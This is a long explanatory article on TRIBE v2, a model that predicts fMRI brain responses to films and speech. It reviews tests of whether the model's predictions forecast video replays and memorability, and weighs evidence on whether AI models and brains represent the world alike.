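Predicting the result of a new experiment before the scan would rule out other explanations for a match. Researchers who already know the result can adjust the images or the timing until the expected map appears, often without meaning to, and can leave out experiments that don't work. They can't do this if they publish the prediction first. A new result would also show whether the model is useful where experts are unsure, whereas any neuroscientist could have predicted that faces would activate the fusiform face area.

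Work with other encoding models has come closer to this. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes earlier studies that synthesised images to drive particular neural responses. *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* (2025) uses an encoding model to generate hypotheses about which categories different brain areas prefer, for later fMRI experiments to test. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, researchers also showed people optimised and synthetic images and measured the effect on their brains.

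Bladon and Bent's synthetic face images would suit a similar test of TRIBE v2. Researchers could publish the model's predicted response to each image, then scan volunteers as they viewed the synthetic images alongside a varied set of ordinary photographs. If the face area in the volunteers' brains responded more strongly to the synthetic images, the model would have predicted something no one had measured before. A weaker response would probably mean that the search had exploited a quirk of the model.

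## Can its predictions tell what people will replay or remember?

TRIBE v2's predictions have so far been a poor guide to what people replay or remember. In a test on YouTube videos, they didn't predict which moments people replay. In a test of which short clips people remember, they did better than ordinary video features on one dataset and worse on another.

Both tests build on neuroforecasting, in which researchers use the brain activity of a few volunteers to predict the behaviour of a much larger public. If a model could predict this brain activity, researchers could make such forecasts without a scanner.

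### Forecasts from real brain recordings

In 2006, Gregory Berns and Sara Moore scanned 32 young people as they listened to songs from MySpace. According to Scientific American's *Brain Scans Predict Pop Hits*, the volunteers' brain activity correlated modestly with the songs' popularity years later.

Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) did something similar with 32 YouTube clips and 36 volunteers in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*. They measured activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that responds to expected rewards. Its activity in the first four seconds of a clip had a correlation of 0.46 with how often the public viewed the video. The volunteers' own choices and ratings did not predict how often the public viewed it. A combination of four brain regions accounted for 28 per cent of the variance in viewing.

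Because there were only 32 clips, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.46 is wide, from about 0.13 to 0.70. The finding also depends on which brain region and which part of the clip the researchers examined. Activity averaged over the whole clip didn't help forecast viewing, and neither did activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people judge what something is worth.

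Other researchers measure how similar viewers' brain responses are, on the theory that a gripping film makes everyone's brain respond to it in the same way. In *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, while 16 people watched the first episode of *The Walking Dead*. The similarity of their responses correlated at 0.40 with the rate of tweets about each scene and at 0.60 with the size of the television audience from minute to minute. Among 12 people who watched 20 Super Bowl advertisements, similarity correlated at 0.81 with the public's ratings but only 0.51 with the volunteers' own. *Engaging narratives evoke similar neural activity and lead to similar time perception* also used the similarity of EEG responses,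 from 20 viewers, to predict how engaging people found each moment of a video.

These EEG results may not carry over to fMRI. When Dmochowski's team scanned 14 other people watching the same advertisements, the similarity of their fMRI responses did not significantly predict the public's ratings ($r = 0.34$). The EEG measure used signals that repeat at least once every two seconds, which is too fast for fMRI's BOLD signal to follow. TRIBE v2 predicts the BOLD signal, so even perfect predictions might miss whatever made the EEG forecasts work.

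### The YouTube replay test

In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) compared TRIBE v2's predictions with YouTube's "most replayed" curves, which use 100 points per video to show which parts viewers go back to. They ran the public model on the first 60 seconds of 48 videos, including music, comedy, science and talks.

They reduced each predicted brain map to one number, its root mean square across all the vertices:

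$$e_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\hat{y}_{t,v}^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_{t,v}$ is the predicted activity at vertex $v$ in second $t$, and $V$ is 20,484. The formula gives a high number when the predicted activity is far from average, so a strong drop counts as much as a strong rise.

This signal and the replay curve could match for reasons unrelated to a video's content. People often replay openings, and predicted activity often declines over the course of a clip. Sahu and Pandey therefore subtracted a fitted trend of the form $a + bt + ct^2$ from each series and correlated what was left. A positive correlation would mean that replays tend to be above their trend at the moments when predicted activity is above its own.

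The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The soundtrack's loudness had a similar correlation, at 0.040. In an earlier trial with only music videos, the researchers found correlations of 0.3 to 0.8, but these disappeared once they controlled for position.

They also trained a regression to predict the replay curve from the full brain maps, but it learned only the typical shape of a replay curve. On videos left out of training, it scored 0.47, the same as predicting the average replay curve of the other videos without any brain maps. With a more flexible correction for position, the regression's score fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched unrelated videos just as well (0.15).

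### What the null result leaves open

Sahu and Pandey conclude that their data rule out a correlation above about 0.14, but not one below 0.1. They limit this claim to the signals they tested, and the main one, the root mean square, is a crude summary. TRIBE v2 tends to predict larger swings where its predictions are more accurate, so the root mean square probably reflects visual and auditory cortex more than regions involved in judging value.

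The researchers also tried five separate brain networks and three cortical regions linked to value and emotion, but none gave a correlation above 0.09. They couldn't test the nucleus accumbens, where Tong and colleagues found their clearest result, because the public weights cover only the cortex. D'Ascoli and colleagues did include that region in their own subcortical predictions.

The public model also can't show how similar different viewers' responses are, because it predicts a single average viewer. To measure this, Sahu and Pandey fitted simple encoding models to the scans of the four Courtois NeuroMod volunteers and compared the four predictions. The similarity between the predictions had a correlation of −0.04 with replays. This is a weak test, because it uses only four people and models whose predictions have a correlation of about 0.15 with real scans.

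The researchers suggest that training on a group removes the unusual responses that a forecast would need. As evidence, they note that the video features inside TRIBE v2 predicted a video's own replay curve slightly better than other videos' curves (0.12 against 0.05), while the predicted brain maps showed no such difference. The features' advantage was not statistically significant in that test ($p = 0.06$), and they call it tentative.

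Nobody has scanned people watching these 48 videos, and real fMRI might have failed to predict replays too, since Tong and colleagues forecast which videos people watch, not which moments they replay. Replays are also an imperfect measure of interest, because someone may go back to catch a missed word. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust marketing tools such as a "virality score" on Replicate, a site that hosts AI models. The score's own maker calls it a heuristic rather than a scientific measurement.

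### What can a predicted brain response add?

TRIBE v2 computes its output entirely from V-JEPA 2, Wav2Vec-BERT and Llama features. If two clips have identical features, their predicted brain responses are identical too. In the terms of information theory, if $x$ stands for a clip's features, $f(x)$ for the predicted response and $b$ for some behaviour, such as remembering the clip, then

$$I(b; f(x)) \le I(b; x)$$

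where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This rule is called the data processing inequality. It means that the predicted response can't contain any information about a clip that the features lack.

If a joke makes volunteers laugh, a real scan may record their reaction even if V-JEPA 2 and Llama do not represent what is funny about it. TRIBE v2's predicted response cannot record it, because the prediction involves no new viewer.

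The inequality limits only what an ideal method could extract. Training on brain data can still help a simple regression with limited data, because it changes which features count most. Suppose that clips with people in them are easier to remember, but the features spread this information thinly over a thousand numbers. A regression with a few hundred examples might miss it. If people in a scene also produce strong brain responses, TRIBE v2 will have learned to emphasise the same information, and the regression may then find it.

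If TRIBE v2's predicted brain responses accurately predict what people will replay or remember, that could simply mean that V-JEPA 2, which supplies its video features, is a good video model. To find out whether training on brain data helps, researchers have to compare those results with predictions made directly from the features that went into TRIBE v2.

### Video memorability

*Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (Rodrigues, 2026) made this comparison for memorability, the probability that viewers later recognise a short clip. The study used 499 three-second clips from the Memento10k collection and 820 longer clips from the VideoMem collection. Rodrigues averaged TRIBE v2's predicted brain maps over time for each clip, then used ridge regression to predict memorability scores from the averaged maps. The control was the same regression with V-JEPA 2 features in place of the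 brain maps.

The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how well the predicted ranking of clips matches the real one.

| Training clips | Test clips | Predicted brain response | V-JEPA 2 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | Memento10k | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | VideoMem | 0.415 | 0.368 |
| Memento10k | VideoMem | 0.377 | 0.301 |
| VideoMem | Memento10k | 0.139 | 0.450 |

The video features did better on Memento10k and the brain predictions did better on VideoMem, whichever dataset supplied the training clips. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the two methods shifted by 0.097 from one dataset to the other, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.032 to 0.160. The reversal also held in all ten of Rodrigues's random splits of the clips into training and test sets.

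The reversal is an unplanned finding, because Rodrigues had planned to test whether the brain predictions would score at least 0.02 higher on Memento10k, and they scored 0.05 lower. With two datasets, there is no way to tell whether clip length, content or something else caused the reversal.

Unfamiliar material probably doesn't explain the loss on Memento10k. The 1,102 clips in BOLD Moments, one of TRIBE v2's training datasets, came from Memento10k. If Rodrigues's 499 clips were a random sample of Memento10k, about 55 of them would also be in BOLD Moments.

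Even on Memento10k, adding the brain predictions to the video features raised the score from 0.594 to 0.609, so the predictions were not redundant. Specialised memorability systems score about 0.67 to 0.74 on such benchmarks, so the combination is still behind the leading methods.

The brain predictions' advantage on VideoMem could have come from compression, since simpler features might carry over better to new clips. Rodrigues checked this by compressing the V-JEPA 2 features and by tuning the regression for the new dataset. When trained on Memento10k, the best of these controls reached 0.325, compared with 0.377 for the brain predictions.

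The control may also have come from a weaker video model than the one inside TRIBE v2. It has 1,024 numbers per clip, the same number that V-JEPA 2 Large produces, while TRIBE v2 uses the larger V-JEPA 2 Giant, which produces 1,408 per layer. The control left out sound and speech too, which TRIBE v2 can use when a clip has them. Some of the advantage on VideoMem could therefore come from better input features rather than from brain data. Sahu and Pandey avoided this problem by taking the features from inside TRIBE v2.

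A stricter control would be to train the same transformer on the same features but with shuffled brain scans. If that model's output predicted memorability equally well, training on the real scans would not have improved the prediction.

Rodrigues also looked at which brain regions carried the information that the video features missed, and found some in all 148. Regions on the underside of the brain that earlier scanning studies had linked to memorability scored only slightly higher than the rest, at 0.179 against 0.171. The timing of the predicted response added no information beyond its average. Recordings with much finer timing than fMRI show the brain's response to memorable images at about 250 to 600 milliseconds, but TRIBE v2 produces only three or four maps for a three-second clip.

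### Recovering the tone of a headline

The predicted maps keep a good deal of information about some kinds of content. *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (Bracher, Intes and Radev, April 2026) tried to infer the emotional tone and stance of news headlines from the maps.

The researchers began by choosing six random scores between 0 and 1 for a headline. Three described emotional tone: how positive the headline was, how energetic, and how much it put someone in control. The other three described stance: how subjective, certain and formal it was. A language model wrote five headlines to fit each set of scores, a synthetic voice read them aloud, and TRIBE v2 predicted the brain response. They repeated this 10,000 times with each of two language models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemma 4 E4B. They then trained a separate network to estimate the original scores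 from the brain maps, along with a range of uncertainty.

The network approximated all six scores for headlines it had not seen. It was less accurate when different language models had written the training and test headlines, so it had partly learned the style of the model that wrote its training headlines.

Bracher and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 Nano to estimate the scores directly from the text, and its estimates were less accurate than those from the brain maps. If the maps were computed from the text, they can't contain more information than it does. But the network that used the maps had learned from thousands of examples with known scores, while GPT-5.4 Nano had only written instructions. Training the same network on TRIBE v2's text and audio features would give a fairer comparison.

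The headlines also followed simple rules. For example, energetic ones used verbs such as "slams" and "surges", and uncertain ones used "might" or "could". The network may have detected traces of these words rather than an emotional response. When the researchers tried it on real headlines from four news organisations, the results seemed plausible, but there were no true scores to check them against.

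Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment concerns information in the model's output, not in human brains. Predicted maps are much easier to read than real scans because they contain no noise. If a more certain headline changes the predicted activity at one vertex by 0.01, a network can learn to use that difference. In a real scan, the signal at a vertex has a standard deviation of about 1 after rescaling, and nearly all of that can be noise. Averaging $n$ independent readings divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to 0.01 at that vertex would take about 10,000 readings.

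## Does its success show that AI models and brains represent the world alike?

TRIBE v2's success is good evidence that AI models and brains carry some of the same information about a film or a story. It is much weaker evidence that they organise this information alike, and it provides almost no evidence about whether they compute it in the same way.

The argument for similarity starts with the three embedding models, Llama 3.2, Wav2Vec-Bert 2.0 and V-JEPA 2. They learned from text, sound and video, not from brain scans, and Meta's team left them unchanged. If their embeddings still predict brain activity, the models and the brain must have something in common. d'Ascoli and colleagues put this strongly in their introduction, describing a "striking convergence" between neural networks and the geometry of representations in the primate brain.

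### Information, geometry and computation

Neuroscientists call this likeness representational alignment, but the term covers claims of different strength. The weakest is that a model and a brain share information, so the representations in one help predict those in the other. A stronger claim is that they share a geometry, meaning that two scenes with similar embeddings in the model also produce similar patterns of brain activity. The strongest is that they compute those representations by the same steps.

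Accurate prediction supports only the claim about information, even when the mapping is linear. Suppose that two systems represent pictures of dogs and cars, each either red or blue. Let $a$ be 0 for a dog and 1 for a car, and let $c$ be 0 for red and 1 for blue. The systems represent each picture as

$$x = (10a,\; c), \qquad y = (a,\; 10c)$$

A weighted sum turns $x$ into $y$ perfectly, so an encoding model would get the highest possible score, even though a red dog is close to a blue dog and far from a red car in the first system, and the reverse is true in the second.

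Researchers can compare the two geometries directly with representational similarity analysis. They measure the distance between every pair of stimuli in the model, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two sets of distances. For the four pictures above, that correlation is −0.49, although each system predicts the other perfectly. d'Ascoli and colleagues report no such comparison between the embeddings and the brain.

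A matching geometry wouldn't show that the model and the brain perform the same computation either. A calculator works out six times seven, while a child who has memorised the times tables recalls the same answer. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that two systems can behave alike while differing greatly inside. They want researchers to also compare a model's internal activity with brain recordings, and to judge the match against how much brains differ from one another.

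TRIBE v2 has not passed a test of that kind, even though it matches the average response better than most people's scans do. It was trained on brain recordings and its predictions contain no scanner noise, so this match doesn't measure how brain-like the original embeddings are.

### Why the transformer makes the inference harder

A linear mapping can only reweight what an embedding already contains. A transformer can also build something new from it. Suppose that a brain area responds when the voice on the soundtrack belongs to the face on the screen. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the face is Rachel's and −1 if it is Monica's, let $x_2$ be the same for the voice, and let the response be $y = x_1 x_2$. If all four combinations are equally common, then

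$$E[x_1 y] = E[x_1^2 x_2] = E[x_2] = 0$$

and likewise $E[x_2 y] = 0$. The response has no correlation with either input, so no weighted sum of the two can predict it. A transformer could learn to predict it well. But neither the video model nor the audio model represents the match between face and voice. The transformer would have learned that from brain scans.

d'Ascoli and colleagues themselves write that the representations of AI models and brains are known not to be linearly related. This is a good reason to use a transformer, but it sits awkwardly with the convergence in their introduction. The more TRIBE v2 gains from its transformer, the more its accuracy depends on what that network learned from the scans, and the less it can tell us about Llama or V-JEPA 2.

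A linear model's success is therefore better evidence that AI models and brains represent the world alike. MedARC's linear entry did well in the 2025 contest, which suggests that the embeddings already contain much of the information needed to predict brain responses.

Researchers could also test how much the predictions depend on what the embedding models learned by running the same system with untrained copies of Llama, Wav2Vec-Bert and V-JEPA 2, which have the same structure but random weights. If the predictions stayed nearly as good, the match would owe little to anything the models had learned about the world. D'Ascoli and colleagues don't report this test.

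### Brain networks in the output layer

The TRIBE v2 paper offers one piece of evidence from inside the model. d'Ascoli and colleagues looked for patterns in the output layer for the unseen subject, whose weights amount to 1,152 brain maps. The researchers summarised these with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for a few underlying maps that can be mixed to approximate all the others:

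$$W \approx A S$$

Here $W$ holds the 1,152 maps, $S$ holds five component maps, and $A$ gives the amount of each component in each original map. Many sets of five maps would fit equally well, because mixing the maps in one set produces another. ICA chooses the set whose maps are most statistically independent.

D'Ascoli and colleagues then compared the components with maps from NeuroSynth, a tool that combines the results of many published brain-imaging studies that share a keyword. They used the keywords "primary auditory", "language", "motion", "default network" and "visual", and computed a Pearson correlation across all vertices for each pair of maps. Each component matched one of the five networks. The researchers plot the correlations and describe them as "high", but don't give the values.

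Meta's researchers call these the "top five components", but ICA doesn't rank components, and they set the program to find exactly five. A different setting might have split the visual component in two or merged the auditory and language ones. They also don't explain how they chose the keywords. If they chose them after seeing the maps, a good match would be less impressive.

A bigger problem is that almost any output layer fitted to brain data should show these networks. If $z$ is the transformer's output, with an average of zero, and $y_v$ is the recorded signal at vertex $v$, the weights that minimise the squared error are

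$$w_v = \left(E[z z^{\top}]\right)^{-1} E[z\, y_v]$$

The only information this formula uses about a vertex is its recorded signal, so two vertices with the same signal get the same weights, whatever $z$ represents. Activity across the auditory cortex tends to rise and fall together during a podcast, so its vertices get similar weights, and ICA groups them together.

Researchers can find such groups without any AI model. In 2006, Jessica Damoiseaux and colleagues applied ICA to scans of people at rest, with no film or story playing, and found consistent networks. The components in TRIBE v2 suggest that its output layer learned real brain organisation rather than noise. But it learned that organisation from the scans, so the components can't show that the AI models had anything like it beforehand.

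### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The broader case for convergence comes from AI research. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data for different purposes. In their account, a photograph and its caption are both projections of the same world, like the shadows in Plato's cave. They expect larger networks to represent the world more similarly than small ones do, because fewer representations work across more data and more tasks.

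Brains learn from the same world as AI models, so they might arrive at the same representation of it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of research on language models, treats brain activity as a third projection of that world, alongside images and text. If this hypothesis is right, larger and more capable models should match the brain better, which researchers can test.

Some recent results are consistent with the idea that AI models and brains represent the world alike. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied seven "omni" models, which process video, audio and text together, and found that the models' similarity to the brain was stable across participants. Encoding models built on these omni models ranked first on the Algonauts leaderboard for unfamiliar films. The researchers also traced the similarity to a small subset of each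 model's internal features, and removing that subset made the brain predictions worse in all three models they tested.

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025, including d'Ascoli and King) examines whether language models and brains perform similar computations. It compared 17 language models with fast recordings of brain activity from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. The models' early layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers best matched later ones. This shared order would be expected if models and brains performed the same steps, but many different systems would also show it, since nearly any of them must process a word before using it to interpret a sentence. TRIBE v2 can't help decide between these explanations because the blood signal it predicts is far too slow to show the order.

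The strongest new evidence for a shared geometry comes from language models alone. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) reports work by Cheng and colleagues in which rotation and scaling were enough to translate between the representations of different language models. This is a much stricter standard than ordinary linear prediction, because rotating points and scaling them all equally preserves their relative distances, so it could never turn one of the dog-and-car systems into the other. But language models learn from largely overlapping text, and their similarity to each other doesn't show that they resemble a brain.

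### Inflated similarity scores

Measures of similarity can also exaggerate the convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that bigger models tend to score as more alike even when there is no relationship between them. Part of the problem is width, the number of values in each embedding. For two unrelated sets of embeddings with widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, measured on $n$ stimuli and scaled to a variance of 1, the total squared covariance that arises by chance is on average

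$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

Wider models therefore start with a higher score. Depth also raises the score because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 possible pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the best match found by chance improves as models get deeper.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the stimuli, so that one model's embedding of a dog might be paired with the other's embedding of a bridge. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. After the correction, the trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared. Models trained on different kinds of data still agreed on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart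 the items were.

The study compares AI models with each other, but brain researchers use some of the same measures and often pick the best layer too, so their scores may be inflated in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical worry that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation instead of a shared grasp of reality.

Evidence that scaling up models improves their match to the brain is also hard to find. AlKhamissi (2025) followed language models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training. The models' match to the brain rose as they learned the rules of language, and was less closely tied to world knowledge and reasoning. Once the models became better than people at predicting the next word, further improvement no longer came with a better match. Model size did not reliably predict the match either.

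### Where models and visual cortex part ways

Researchers have compared models and brains for longest in vision, and there the two don't seem to be becoming more alike. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault treats convergence as the default expectation and lists where it fails.

Mineault first points out that neural networks account for only about half of the variance in the activity of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and that their scores have stayed similar for ten years. He cites a 2025 study by Drew Linsley and colleagues, which found that once models classified more than about 70 per cent of images correctly, the more accurate they were, the worse they explained these neurons' activity. Another study from that year found that training models on more data kept improving their match to human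 behaviour, but their match to neurons levelled off.

Artificial networks also seem to represent many things that the inferior temporal (IT) cortex doesn't. In 2026, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reversed the usual test and found that predicting a network's units from neurons was harder than predicting neurons from the network. Recordings capture only a small sample of the neurons in an area, so some asymmetry might arise even if the full representations matched. But sampling wouldn't easily explain why the neurons were better at predicting networks that had been made more resistant to deliberately misleading images. Mineault thinks ordinary networks pick up many fragile features that brains lack.

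Other researchers have found a small set of dimensions that brains and many different networks share. Mineault thinks both findings can be true, because the usual methods give most weight to the few dimensions that vary most. A model can share those dimensions with the brain and still have many others of its own that vary less. TRIBE v2's scores can't reveal these extra dimensions, because an encoding model learns to ignore features that don't help it predict brain responses.

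*Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) compared models with macaque IT cortex on moving images. World models, which learn by predicting how a scene will develop, matched the cortex most closely. V-JEPA 2 is a model of this general kind, so Meta's choice of video model looks sensible. But in the macaques, early responses depended mainly on what an object looked like, while later ones represented its motion regardless of appearance. No model reproduced this change. A model can therefore predict IT cortex better than other models do and still not process motion as the cortex does.

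### Predicting the right area for the wrong reason

Even an accurate prediction can depend on a coincidence. Mariya Toneva, who co-developed the speech model RABBiT, gives an example from her own research in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026). Language models that had processed only written text could predict activity in parts of the auditory cortex that respond to speech sounds.

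The explanation was word length. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so a model that represents the number of letters can predict activity in an area that responds to the number of sounds. Toneva's team located the information about word length inside the language model and removed it, and the model could no longer predict activity in auditory cortex. This is more convincing than a correlation because it shows which information the prediction depended on.

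This kind of coincidence could arise in TRIBE v2 in another way. Its text stream sums the words in each half-second, so it also reflects how fast someone is speaking. A text-only version could use speaking rate to predict activity in auditory cortex without representing any sound. Toneva points out that her team spotted the problem because neuroscientists already understand auditory cortex fairly well. A similar coincidence would be much harder to recognise in the prefrontal cortex, where text gives TRIBE v2 its best predictions over large areas.

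### An audit that found no alignment

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, goes furthest in the sceptical direction. The study introduces L-PACT, a set of four tests that a claim of alignment has to pass together:

- The model's features must predict brain activity better than simple baselines and deliberately broken versions of the same features.
- The pattern of the model's matches across brain areas must resemble the pattern found between brains.
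- Removing one linguistic property from the model must harm the predictions that should depend on it more than others.
- The match must come close enough to the match between repeated brain recordings.

Jia applied the four tests to six language models and three sets of electrical and magnetic brain recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the tests. In every case, a control did at least as well as the real features. The controls included random numbers and the model's features shifted in time so they no longer lined up with the words.

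The audit provides little evidence about studies in which prediction clearly works, because only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test had a positive correlation with the brain recordings. In the rest, the model's features failed to predict anything, so there was no apparent alignment for the controls to explain.

The test was also very strict, because a model had to beat the best of eight demanding controls. If the real features and the eight controls were all equally good, the real features would come first only one time in nine, and noise could easily hide a small real advantage. One of the controls shuffled the labels of the model's layers, which leaves plenty of language information in place. Jia acknowledges that the controls may absorb some real language-related signal.

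Jia did check that the method can detect a match. An artificial signal passed all four tests, and in one dataset a person's brain activity from one session passed the pattern test against another session. In a second dataset, the equivalent comparison between different people failed, so a language model's failure there means little.

The audit was also narrow. Its largest model had 1.7 billion weights, 134 of its 146 comparisons came from a single dataset, and none of its main datasets used fMRI. The audit's most useful contribution is the time-shifted control. D'Ascoli and colleagues could apply it to TRIBE v2 by pairing each scan with embeddings from the wrong part of the film. This would be a stricter test than their comparison with random series, and it would show how much of the score depends on the film's content.

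### Stimuli that make models disagree

If several models predict the brain equally well, at most one of them can be right about how the brain works. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that hundreds of different models predict how neurons in the visual system respond about equally well.

Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues used a harder test to tell the leading models apart. They used each model to create a series of images meant to drive a chosen neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far beyond its normal range. They then showed the images to monkeys and recorded the neuron's response. Models that had seemed equally good differed in how well their images controlled the neuron's firing.

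Testing a model on images made with it can reveal many errors that don't show up on ordinary photographs. Suppose a neuron responds to curved outlines, but a model wrongly treats it as responding to fur. Animals have both, so the model will predict the neuron's responses to photographs well. But when researchers use the model to make an image with more and more fur and no extra curves, the neuron's response won't increase as the model predicts.

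In an interview, Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia University recommends testing models on "controversial" stimuli, which researchers design so that competing models make different predictions. Nearly all people and models can read a normal handwritten 3 or 7, so researchers can't use such digits to tell the models apart. But if one model classifies an ambiguous digit as a 3 and another as a 7, researchers can ask people to classify it and see which model agrees with them.

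The method would suit TRIBE v2. Researchers could search for short clips for which its predictions differ from those of MIRAGE, which predicts the same kind of responses from a single omni model, and scan people watching them. The existing tests use films that weren't chosen to make the models' predictions differ, and a high score on them is consistent with many rival accounts of the brain.

### Making a language model less like the brain

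If models resemble brains only by coincidence, removing the resemblance should not make a model worse. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried removing it from small versions of the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. They used fMRI recordings from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six reading stories from a radio programme.

They attached a second output to each model, which learned to predict the scans from the model's embeddings. During training, they reversed the signal this output sent back, so the rest of the model learned to make the output's predictions fail while it continued to train on predicting words. For comparison, they trained a second version the same way but shuffled the scans, so there was no real link between text and brain to remove.

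Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs of models that predicted words about equally well but differed clearly in how well they predicted the brain. They tested both models in each pair on more than 200 language datasets. Overall, the less brain-like model did worse significantly more often than it did better. It also did worse on average in grammar, meaning, word structure, reasoning and discourse, though none of these five differences was individually significant when averaged across the models and texts. The results for GPT-2 were weaker. They narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* ($p = 0.055$) and were inconsistent with the radio stories, where the method had removed less of the match to the brain.

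Training in the opposite direction supports the finding. Merlin and Toneva tuned models to predict brain responses more accurately, and these models outperformed the shuffled version in every setting and the original models in most.

The researchers conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. The experiment shows that the information shared by models and brains is useful for language, so it can't all be as trivial as word length. But the shuffled control lost no particular information, so the comparison can't separate the effect of becoming less brain-like from the effect of losing any useful information. A stricter control would remove a similar amount of linguistic information, chosen without reference to the brain.

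The tests also measured how easily a simple classifier could extract facts about language from the embeddings, rather than how well the models wrote or answered questions. The less brain-like models still predicted words, the task they were built for, about as well as before. A language model's representation can apparently move somewhat away from the brain's without making the model worse at its main task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competence forces the two representations to be alike.

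## Can a model that predicts brain activity also explain the brain?

TRIBE v2 can help researchers look for an explanation of how the brain works, but it doesn't provide one. It predicts where and when the blood signal will change during a film, not how neurons produce the change. Neuroscientists disagree about whether better predictive models will lead to such an explanation, and about what would count as one.

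*The Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange on this question on 11 November 2026 between Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, who had earlier listed where AI models and visual cortex fail to converge. They planned to continue it live at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting four days later. According to the society's *Featured Panel Sessions*, Brunton argues that brains evolved to control bodies, so studying neural computation without the body limits what researchers can learn. Mineault replies that foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, are building a data ecosystem in which prediction makes mechanistic insight possible.

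Mineault therefore argues that prediction is a way to reach understanding, not that a high score is understanding in itself. A lot of money depends on whether he is right. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on training networks with vast amounts of brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink released or began building such models in 2026.

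### The case for predictive models

d'Ascoli and colleagues want one model to replace many narrow ones. A laboratory that studies faces and another that studies speech can each adjust their own model until it fits, and neither model has to predict what happens when a face speaks. A single model has to handle all three cases with the same weights, so it is harder to rescue with special assumptions. The researchers compare this change to the one in structural biology, where AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, replaced many separate small-scale efforts.

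The second argument is that the model could reduce the amount of scanning needed. Meta says TRIBE v2 lets researchers test theories without human subjects. The paper's more modest claim is that the model can screen experiments before anyone runs them. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and the model's predictions support 70 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 25 hypotheses, 7 of them true. By testing only those 25, the laboratory can find most of the real effects with a quarter of the scanning.

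Screening also loses three true hypotheses in this example, and they may be the most interesting ones. A model is most likely to miss effects that depend on something its features don't represent, and those are the effects that most need a new theory. Screening does save effort, but it favours hypotheses that fit what the model has already learned.

Mineault has proposed using digital twins and foundation models for this kind of in-silico experiment, according to *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*. The neuroscientist Andreas Tolias says researchers can study a digital twin with the tools they use to interpret AI systems. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), Mineault reviews predictions from 2014 and concludes that tool-driven neuroscience has produced useful results, sometimes by showing that a capability was worth having even when the proposed method failed.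 That record is part of his case for building new tools, though he notes that turning neuroscience into treatments is still hard.

The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* attributes these models' predictive success to patterns of activity that many neurons produce together. When monkeys compare two stimuli shown one after the other, for example, all the neurons in their prefrontal cortex take part in collective patterns that represent both "what" and "when", rather than separate neurons representing each. Animals performing the same task have similar patterns, even though no two animals have the same neurons.

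In a simple version of this idea, the recorded activity of individual $s$ is

$$x_s(t) = A_s\,z(t) + e_s(t)$$

where $z(t)$ gives the strength of each shared pattern, $A_s$ describes how the patterns appear in that individual's recordings, and $e_s$ is everything else. Every individual's data then help to estimate the same $z(t)$, and adding a new person requires only a new $A_s$. TRIBE v2's shared transformer and personal output layers follow the same structure.

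The equation also shows why good predictions don't reveal which patterns the brain uses. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$A_s\,z(t) = (A_s M^{-1})\,(M z(t))$$

so a model built on the patterns $Mz$ predicts exactly as well as one built on $z$. The evidence for shared patterns also comes mainly from recordings of individual neurons. An fMRI voxel pools so many neurons that two quite different patterns among them can produce the same blood signal.

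### The mouse visual cortex model

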